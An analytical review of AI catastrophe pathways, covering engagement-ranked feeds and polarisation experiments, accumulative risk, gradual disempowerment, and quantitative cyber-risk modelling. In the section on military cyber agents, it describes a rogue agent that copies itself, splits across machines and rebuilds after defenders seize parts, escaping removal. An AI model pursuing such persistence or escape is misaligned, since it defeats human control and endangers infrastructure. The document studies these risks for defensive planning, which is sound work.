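RAND's team looked for ways the last few thousand people on Earth could be killed. David Chapman's *Better without AI* (2023) is about disasters that would leave most of humanity alive, which he calls "medium-sized apocalypses". According to the book's blurb, quoted in chavenet's MetaFilter post *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), they could reach "the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions". Chapman thinks such disasters fall between two fields. People in AI ethics mostly study how today's systems treat individuals unfairly, and people in AI safety mostly study how future systems might kill everyone.

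Chapman also thinks that people are afraid of the wrong thing. Discussions of dangerous AI tend to turn into discussions of whether a machine could have a mind with its own plans. He doubts that intelligence brings power by itself, and would rather look for large concentrations of power that nobody keeps in check, whether or not a mind controls them. The software that decides what billions of people read and watch every day already has this kind of power.

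Chapman also argues through stories. He complains that people worried about AI have collected dozens of plausible scenarios that end badly and none that end well, and he adds more that end badly. But his main scenario, like the Lloyd's blackout story, uses existing technology or a slight extension of it, so researchers can already test some of its steps.

### From clicks to war

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Chapman uses the name Mooglebook for the recommender systems of the largest technology companies. The companies earn money from attention, so they train these systems to maximise engagement (clicks, replies, shares and time spent). The software shows people whatever has kept similar people clicking, regardless of its politics, and Chapman thinks this is often whatever makes them angry with some other group. In Chapman's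 scenario, the groups grow further apart, the institutions that used to settle their disputes lose support, and the groups eventually fight. In one version, where the software also writes the posts, the result is a world war.

As a risk pathway, the case has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Ranking posts for engagement shows people more hostile material. To test this, researchers would compare a platform's ranking with a neutral ordering of the same posts.
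2. The hostile material makes people dislike their opponents more. This calls for experiments that change some people's feeds at random.
3. The dislike changes what people do. Survey answers are a poor guide here, so researchers would need records of votes, threats or violence.
4. Institutions become weaker. Courts, elections and newspapers would have to do worse where engagement-ranked feeds spread earlier, after allowing for other causes such as recessions.
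5. Large-scale conflict follows. Historians would need to find a conflict that would probably have been much smaller without the feeds.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which sensational, moralising or toxic posts, and posts attacking the other side, got more engagement. A field experiment supports a causal link for toxic posts. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than non-political posts. A system trained on engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

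### What happens when researchers change the feed

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academics change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. The results came out in 2023. Each Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants and lasted three months. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithm's ordering with a newest-first feed, and they ran the same test with about 21,000 people on Instagram. In another, they removed posts that other people had reshared. In a third, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

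None of these experiments detectably changed *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. A small effect is still possible, since Nyhan's team could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have contained less of it than usual.

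Later researchers worked without the platforms' help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears on screen. Piccardi's team did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and published the study in *Science* in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight criteria, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classed the post as hostile if it met at least four. Such posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw at the start. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week it moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others.

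Stray's team ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They compared five new ways of choosing posts with the platforms' own. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The third added posts that contradict political stereotypes, the fourth added posts likely to interest supporters of both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

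| Experiment | What people saw | How they felt about the other party | What they did online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues: newest-first feed, three months | More politics and more untrustworthy sources; less incivility on Facebook | No detectable change | Less time on both platforms |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts, one week | 91% less hostile material | 2.1 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | No detectable change |
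| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts, one week | 23% more hostile material | 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8) | No detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues: five new rankings pooled, six months | More conciliatory posts or more news | Gap between feelings for the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 |

The experiments support Chapman's second step, but the effects are small. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts made people about two degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer", on which they rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Stray's team found that their main index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. That is less than a quarter of the smallest effect Nyhan's team could have ruled out, so the later results don't contradict the earlier ones.

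Piccardi's team calculated that a change of two degrees on the feeling thermometer equals about three years of growing hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than anyone has shown it to be. On questions the browser extension displayed during scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

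The sizes of the two effects don't quite fit either. A 91 per cent cut warmed people by an estimated 2.1 degrees. If the effect is proportional, a 23 per cent increase should cool them by only about 0.5 degrees, but the estimate was 2.5. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds, so they may have been unlike anything these users normally saw. The true effect may also be much smaller than the estimate, since the interval goes down to 0.2.

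The third step, from feelings to actions, has little support. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, and they note that researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party leads to violence. Their results for X also weaken the idea that a platform needs outrage to hold people's attention, because people with the more conciliatory feeds used X slightly more. But people with those feeds used Facebook and Reddit slightly less and reported somewhat worse experiences, so a company might still prefer its old ranking.

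### What these experiments can't show

Both groups in a feed experiment live in the same society and watch the same politicians. If politicians have become nastier because ranking for engagement rewards it, both groups have been affected, and comparing them would miss it. Stray's team expects a larger effect than they found if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people would adapt their posts to what the new ranking rewards. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

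Switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 X users to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on some issues to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. One likely reason is that people kept following the new accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The Meta experiments mostly took something away from people who had been using Facebook for years, so they may have missed effects that were already there and didn't reverse.

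We also learn little about very rare cases from averages. Suppose that ranking for engagement drives one user in 100,000 to political violence. On a platform with 200 million users, that would be 2,000 people, but a sample of 9,386 users would be unlikely to include even one. Users who volunteer to let academics watch their feeds may also be less extreme than those most likely to become violent.

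Stray's team ran its experiment for six months, which is long for an experiment but short for political change. The team thinks users take about three months to adjust to a change, so it suspects the small effect it measured had already settled. That is some evidence against the idea that hostility in individual users keeps building up, but we can't infer from it how parties, newspapers and voters would influence each other over twenty years.

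### Institutions and conflict

No comparable experiments exist for the last two steps, because nobody can randomly assign different social media to different countries. Institutions might also weaken for reasons unrelated to polarisation. Law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, whose work Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, argue that the design of AI systems is incompatible with civic institutions such as universities and a free press, even when nobody misuses the systems. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, two of their reasons are that people who hand their thinking to a machine don't develop expertise, and that automated decisions skip the moments of reflection and conflict in which an institution might change course.

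If Hartzog and Silbey are right, fixing every social media feed would not be enough to protect institutions. Their argument is easier to test than Chapman's fourth step, because offices adopt AI at different times. Researchers could compare benefit agencies that automated early with similar ones that didn't, and measure how many decisions judges later overturned and how well staff coped when the software failed.

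Myanmar is the nearest modern precedent for the step to conflict. In 2017 its army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country, and in 2018 UN investigators said that Facebook had helped to spread hatred against them. But the army organised the expulsions, and the persecution of the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed. The case is good evidence that people can use a platform to spread hatred, but weaker evidence that ranking for engagement can create a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

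Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the older example of the printing press in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). It spread religious polemics across Europe and plausibly contributed to a long series of wars, including the Thirty Years' War. He thinks inventions usually act as catalysts in this way, combining with existing political conflicts. The Thirty Years' War began more than 150 years after Gutenberg started printing, so researchers running a six-month experiment on readers in the 1450s would have seen no sign of it.

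### Many small disasters, or one large one

Chapman's chain starts with one kind of software, but in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers what many kinds might do together. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk: a sudden existential catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligence. In *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to recover, until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

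In the decisive version, a superintelligence can reach nearly every part of society at once, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative version, each AI system directly damages only a few institutions. The damage then spreads to other institutions, and each new failure is harder to repair because the earlier ones have used up money, trust and attention. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

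Her main illustration is the "perfect storm MISTER", a story set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. People can no longer tell real news from fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

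The story doesn't separate the effect of the slow damage from the effect of the attack. According to Kasirzadeh's theory, a weakened society could collapse after a fairly modest shock. But the attack in the story causes simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too. A better illustration would have the same modest shock hit a healthy society and a damaged one, and explain why only the healthy one recovers.

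Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so the example supports her claim that crises spread quickly better than her claim that the damage could be permanent. She still needs evidence for the final step in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, where attempts to recover fail.

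Kasirzadeh's distinction helps with the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety that Chapman complains about. If small harms can add up to a catastrophe, people who study biased or manipulative software may be studying the early stages of an existential risk, even if they don't think of it that way. Kasirzadeh proposes that international bodies monitor the most advanced systems, as they do nuclear weapons, and that separate regulators watch each part of society and share what they find.

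### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people, and that AI could end that dependence.

Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American income has gone to labour. Companies therefore have a reason to make things that workers want, such as coffee they like to drink. If AI does the work instead, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to give them what they want.

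Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even a dictator has to keep enough people on his side to staff the police. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used machines to keep order would need its citizens much less. Culture depends on people too. An ideology that killed all its followers has until now died with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

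This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and countries that do the same fall behind their neighbours. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit's team calls *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable but have less and less influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't get even basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The team thinks this could eventually lead to extinction.

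Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the argument about governments. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that governments living on oil money tend to depend less on their citizens and be less responsive to them. Norway fits this pattern less well, because it remained a democracy after finding a great deal of oil. But it was already a democracy by then, and it still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has stopped needing its people for all of these at once, so we can test only parts of the theory against history.

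### Why studying one system at a time can mislead

People usually expect institutions to correct each other, with governments regulating companies and newspapers criticising governments. Kulveit's team argues that these connections can also spread damage. A company that gets rich by replacing its workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws that would protect them.

A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. An economist who studied only household incomes would call the policy a success, even though a political scientist might see it as the start of a dictatorship.

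A toy model makes the general point. Let x be the damage to the economy and y the damage to government. Each year both repair a fifth of their existing damage, suffer one new point, and receive a fraction c of the other's damage:

x(next year) = 0.8x + cy + 1

y(next year) = 0.8y + cx + 1

If the two don't affect each other (c = 0), the damage to each levels off at 5 points. If c is 0.15, it levels off at 20. If c is 0.25, it keeps growing. A researcher who looked only at how quickly the economy repairs its own damage would find the same reassuring rate in all three cases. The numbers are invented, but they show why the links between systems can matter more than the condition of any one system.

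Chin turns gradual disempowerment into a flowchart, in which widespread AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Most of the risk management comes late in this chart, through controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. In Chin's chart of a sudden takeover, people have to act before anyone builds the system. A one-way chart is easy to check step by step, but it can't show feedback, such as job losses changing politics in ways that then affect jobs.

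### People fight back

The fraction c could also be negative, if trouble in one system makes people repair the other. With c at −0.15, the damage in the toy model levels off at about 3 points, lower than if the systems were separate. Jedlička makes roughly this objection to both theories. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes things worse, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without serious opposition.

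Jedlička cites past and recent examples of resistance to new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, opponents of AI have held hunger strikes, and some people have tried to sabotage AI models by poisoning training data. Jedlička adds that workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a permanent, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

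He overstates the charge a little. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and in one of her feedback loops people resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest and revolution, but think AI could help governments detect and stop unrest before it became a threat. The machine-breakers had little lasting success. Whether resistance works depends on whether the people resisting still have something their opponents need. A strike is powerful when nobody else can do the strikers' work, and the theory of gradual disempowerment is about what happens when AI can do it.

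Resistance may also do damage. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from the expectation of powerful AI, before the technology arrives. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them useless might support extreme movements, and a bloc that depends on AI companies for its living might organise against them. Chapman similarly worries that people might revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to survive. Adding human conflict to a scenario therefore makes the outcome less certain, though not necessarily better.

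### Why these theories are hard to refute

A theory of slow decline can be compatible with a lot of good news. Kulveit's team includes a simplified chart in which wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before it has automated everything. Rising wages are therefore no evidence against the theory, at least for now. Under the theory, relative disempowerment would also look like prosperity, and the team warns that some of the harms may be difficult to recognise in advance. They may be right about all of this, but it leaves a sceptic with very little evidence to cite against the theory.

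Kasirzadeh responds to the possible objection that accumulative risk is too complicated to track. She argues that its complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how the world works and encourages people to monitor several systems at once. But people also need to know which readings are dangerous, and she leaves those thresholds to later research. Without them, people can't tell whether a calm period is safe or is leading up to a dangerous threshold.

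Simulations can make such a theory look more exact than it is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, a figure taken partly from studies of companies that outsource work, and also tests values from 3 to 15 per cent. Compounding alone would halve an institution's capacity in about 23 years at 3 per cent, and in just over four years at 15 per cent. One study cited in support of the 8 per cent found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of a skill *each month*. At that rate they would retain less than 30 per cent of the skill after a year, so the study gives little support to an annual loss of 8 per cent.

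Direct measurements are better, though they have only just begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with a language model, such as users adopting distorted beliefs or acting in ways that don't reflect their own values. Signs of distorted beliefs became noticeably more common from June 2025, while signs of distorted actions were rarer and increased more slowly. Part of the data comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend might reflect a change in who gives ratings or in what they use AI for. The measurements also concern individuals, who could lose influence over companies and governments while keeping all their own opinions.

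Kulveit's team suggests measures that are closer to the theory, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how well democratic processes still influence policy. These measures would test the theory if the team predicted beforehand how they should change together. It could predict, for instance, that within ten years, governments in countries where AI does much more of the work will respond less to voters than governments in similar countries that adopted it slowly. If Jedlička is right that countries will diverge, there will be enough variation to check this. Ten years without any such difference would count against the theory, unless its supporters had explained before the results came in why the effect should take longer.

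## AI-enabled cyberattack: from causal steps to numbers

A cyberattack divides into steps much more neatly than the slow decline of an institution does. Attackers have to get into a network, find the machines they want and do something to them, and failing at any of these usually ends the attack. Investigators have documented thousands of earlier attacks, so researchers have data on some of the steps. Researchers have therefore gone further in putting numbers on cyberattack than on any other causal pathway for AI risk.

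### A weapon that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar's study of military cyber agents sets out a pathway without attaching numbers to it. They object to vague accounts of loss of control on practical grounds. If catastrophe requires a superintelligence, and nobody can say how it would cause harm, governments can reasonably wait for clearer warnings. Dubber and Lazar want to describe a danger that governments could start preparing for now.

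Dubber and Lazar also think that specialists in military ethics have focused on the wrong weapons. Most of that debate is about "killer robots", but they compare a robot's escape from its operators to an industrial accident because the robot, unlike software, would soon need fuel, ammunition and repairs.

Dubber and Lazar think that joining existing AI tools into one agent should be far easier than building a superintelligence, but it could still be hard. If seven tools each work correctly 90 per cent of the time, all seven succeed only 48 per cent of the time, unless the agent detects failures and tries again. This is the function of the planner, the one component still missing in 2025.

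An agent could threaten an enemy's electricity or water. It could also act as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. This might appeal most to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could then push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

This is the most speculative part of their argument. A deterrent works only if the enemy believes in it, but a state that shows how its agent would get into a network also shows the enemy which vulnerabilities to fix. Dubber and Lazar themselves note that nuclear powers have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions, so governments evidently see some drawbacks in automatic weapons.

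In Dubber and Lazar's account, whether a bad cyberattack becomes a catastrophe depends on whether anyone can get rid of the agent afterwards. An agent might spread copies of itself around the world, or divide itself among many machines and keep spares of each part. If defenders seized some of the machines, the rest could rebuild what was missing. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model divided in this way would be slow and unreliable, but they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

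Defenders might not notice so much data moving. Dubber and Lazar cite four breaches in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without being promptly detected. But one large theft is easier to hide than a large model running for months on someone else's expensive chips.

Another objection is that AI agents are too easily confused to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can read a computer network more easily than a battlefield, and that even simple programs have done great harm. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that spread by themselves) of a few hundred kilobytes each, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. However, their victims recovered, and the case for catastrophe depends on an agent that keeps coming back.

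Dubber and Lazar recommend three kinds of precaution:

- **Limiting the spread of such agents.** Governments should not hand them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models that can carry out whole attacks.
- **Better detection.** Operators of power and water systems need software that recognises unusual behaviour, and decoy machines where they can trap and study an agent.
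- **Tougher infrastructure.** Operators should separate their networks from each other, and keep manual controls and paper records.

They doubt a ban would work, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state's methods become useless once inspectors have examined them.

As they admit, much of this is old advice that operators have neglected, partly because of the cost. A water company deciding whether to pay for manual controls would want to know how much damage they are likely to prevent, which it can't work out from a list of steps.

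### Which premises have held up

Evidence since 2025 best supports the claim about the planner. Dubber and Lazar thought a reliable planner was plausible if AI kept improving at long tasks, and METR's measurements show that it did. AISI's finding that a model completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts also supports the claim.

How much a 30 per cent success rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can try five times, with the same odds each time, has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But AISI's test had no defenders, and real ones might notice the first failure. A government that wanted an automatic deterrent would need something much more reliable.

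We can't infer from AISI's result whether states want these agents, or whether a divided model could survive a worldwide effort to remove it. We can also infer little about loss of control, because the testers had asked the model to attack. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, covered in the next section, is better evidence on that point.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use two standard diagrams to calculate the probability of a disaster. A *fault tree*, like the one Barrett and Baum drew for superintelligence, works backwards from the disaster to its causes. An *event tree* starts with a single event and traces what might happen next.

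Imagine a water company that is worried about attackers stopping its pumps. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In any one attack, they have a 20 per cent chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 10 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw. Either is enough, so a fault tree joins them with an OR gate. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.1) = 0.28.

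The attackers must also reach the pump controls, which they do in 25 per cent of the cases where they get in. An AND gate combines the two steps by multiplying their probabilities, so the pumps stop in 0.28 × 0.25 = 7 per cent of attacks.

An event tree can continue from there. Staff have an 80 per cent chance of restarting the pumps by hand. If they fail, there is a 50 per cent chance that a neighbouring company can supply the water. A long shortage therefore follows 10 per cent of stoppages, or 0.7 per cent of attacks. Training that raised the chance of a manual restart to 90 per cent would halve this figure, regardless of how the attackers got in.

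American nuclear regulators first used both diagrams on a large scale in their Reactor Safety Study of 1975. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, recounts the history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. Regulators had once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, and they needed numbers to do so.

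Critics attacked the 1975 study, and regulators withdrew part of their support for it in 1979. But it had found that much of the risk came from apparently minor faults rather than the spectacular failures that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such faults. American regulators now use a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

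AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, and add safeguards when a model passes some level of ability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that these measurements are only one input to a risk estimate. The harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how well the victims defend themselves. Few people have published calculations that include these factors. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is one attempt, and models how AI might help someone develop a destructive worm like WannaCry or NotPetya.

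### From a pathway to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a general method with six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Most of the modellers on both projects work at SaferAI.

**The researchers chose an attacker, a target, a type of attack and a harm for each scenario.** Their initial categories allowed 560 combinations. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and ones where AI would hardly help. The remaining nine range from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. They measure all harm in dollars, although an attack on infrastructure could also kill people.

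**Split the path into parts.** The expected harm in a year is

R = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A is how often each one tries in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Keeping N and A separate shows whether AI brings in new attackers or helps existing ones attack more often. To break down P, the modellers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting in or stealing data. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. As with Carlsmith's premises, each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

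Adding steps to a model does not always improve it. Experts find narrow questions easier, and defenders can use a detailed model to see where they might stop an attack. But a list of ways into a network will miss some, and an expert who is asked only whether the attackers get in can allow for methods that aren't on the list.

**Estimate the risk without AI.** This baseline comes from incident records, case studies and experts, and mostly covers years when few criminals used AI. To check that its expert reviewers were paying attention, Murray's team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one of them, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the result comes from only one person.

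For evidence of what AI can do, the team examined more than 20 sets of security tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that researchers had reported to companies for rewards. Neither tests whether an AI can deceive an employee, so for steps like that the experts have to guess from the AI's technical skill.

**Experts interpret the test results.** For each test problem, the team asks experts how likely a step would be to succeed if that problem were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

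The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in all, for a single kind of attack, in which a criminal group extorts money from a small business. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, play five different security experts. One human expert reviewed the answers.

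**Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainties.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and calculates the harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible harms instead of a single figure. Taking all the values in each run from the same expert avoids combining guesses from people who had different attacks in mind.

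### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they leave out the detailed steps inside P.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 32 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $320 million |

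The uplift is $220 million a year. If AI only doubled the number of attempts, the damage would rise by $100 million, and if it only improved the success rate, by $60 million. The remaining $60 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A test of either effect alone would miss that part.

The rise from 5 to 8 per cent might come from small improvements throughout the attack. If an attack has five steps, raising each step's chance of success from 55 to 60 per cent raises the overall chance from about 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. An AI that helps a little at every step can therefore raise the expected damage by more than half.

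Now suppose the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent. With everything else fixed, the annual damage could be anywhere from $160 million to $640 million. If the damage per success is also uncertain, between $5 million and $20 million, the range for annual damage widens to between $80 million and $1.28 billion, and its low end is below the damage without AI.

Both inputs are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges together unless something links them. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being that high and they are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are. If the same skilled attackers succeed more often and choose richer victims, the chance could be almost 10 per cent. The risk of a very bad year would then be up to ten times as high, even though the range for each input is the same.

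Uncertainty can also raise the average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray's team calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

If the best guess for attempts per group is 8, but the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 24, the mean is 10. This raises the expected damage from $320 million to $400 million, even though the best guess is still 8.

### What the nine models found

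In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The expected damage rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both sets of tests. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. AI increased each of the four factors in at least one model, and no single factor explained most of the uplift.

Murray and colleagues publish these results as an illustration and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons within each model may be more useful. In the model of extorting a small business, attackers without AI have more trouble gaining extra privileges on a machine than moving from one machine to the next. With AI from late 2025, moving between machines becomes harder than gaining privileges. A defender who studied only past attacks might therefore strengthen the wrong part of the network.

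SaferAI found that the same model's risk estimates rose much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. One possible reason is that BountyBench is more realistic, so a good score gives experts more reason to worry. Another is that its problems are generally harder.

Human experts and the ones Claude simulated disagreed sharply about the total for this model, the only one for which the team had both sets of estimates. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. The formula multiplies three quantities together, so if all three are 70 per cent too low, the total is about 37 times too low. In some cases, the human experts predicted an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the one based on Claude's estimates.

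We can't assume that the humans were right. One of them estimated that a factor would be three times *lower* with AI than without it, apparently after overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Of the experts who disagreed with the rest of the group, some gave suitably wide ranges, but others were confident. If the humans were closer to the truth, the eight models that rely on Claude probably underestimate the risk.

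Two of the nine models cover sabotage of infrastructure, the kind of attack that worries Dubber and Lazar. But in these models people direct the attacks, and the method suits harms that happen many times a year. An attack by a rogue agent would be a single event with no precedent, so there is no baseline to compare it with. Murray's team also says its method probably underestimates total harm when rare disasters account for much of it, and recommends modelling those disasters separately. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. There is therefore still no numerical estimate for the part of Dubber and Lazar's pathway that makes it a catastrophe.

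### Broad bands instead of dollars

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, offers a less precise alternative. Nuclear engineers developed *probabilistic risk assessment* to trace how failures combine and estimate how likely each combination is. Wisakanto's team adapts it to systems whose failures nobody can list in advance.

Murray's team starts from a few kinds of attack. Wisakanto's starts from the AI system and works through its abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace pathways forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from the harms to whatever would make them possible. They also consider harm from incompetence, which a model of deliberate attacks leaves out. For the likelihood, the team suggests the formula

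P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do).

Assessors then put likelihood and severity into broad bands and combine them in a table with ten levels of risk.

This method should be better at finding dangers that nobody has thought about, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming. Broad bands also avoid false precision when the evidence is poor, but they can hide changes that matter. A band from $100 million to $1 billion would contain both totals in the worked example, so an assessor could report no change even though the damage had more than tripled. Bands are good enough for deciding which dangers to investigate, but a company that wants to know whether a safeguard is worth $50 million a year needs finer estimates.

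### What the estimates leave out

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of unsolved problems in this kind of modelling, after a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the SaferAI modellers co-authored the paper, so it is partly a criticism of their own work.

The experts disagree about how to structure a model. Fault trees, event trees and more elaborate networks rest on different assumptions, so teams that use different structures may struggle to compare their results. A model's inputs may also be linked. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most models assume no such links. Five inputs make ten pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs make 45, so estimating every link would require many more guesses from the same experts.

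Missing pathways are a simpler but possibly bigger problem. Nine kinds of attack are a small part of what attackers could do, so the total for all nine is best seen as a lower limit. It can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. SaferAI's models hold defences constant while AI improves, even though AI helps defenders too. If a type of attack becomes profitable, more criminals will try it and victims will spend more on protection, which will change the estimates for both sides. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an association of AI companies, recommends updating such models regularly for this reason. Jackson and colleagues would also update them after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI, but they doubt that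 the field has enough people and money to keep up.

Some protections don't depend on predicting the attacker. Touzet's team found that all five industries it studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against particular failures. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee about an AI model's behaviour, because its makers don't fully understand how it works. It is easier to give one about a water pump. If the pump has no network connection, an attacker can't switch it off through the network, however capable the attacker's AI is. For the worst outcomes, this may be a better reason to follow Dubber and Lazar's advice than any estimate of the damage.

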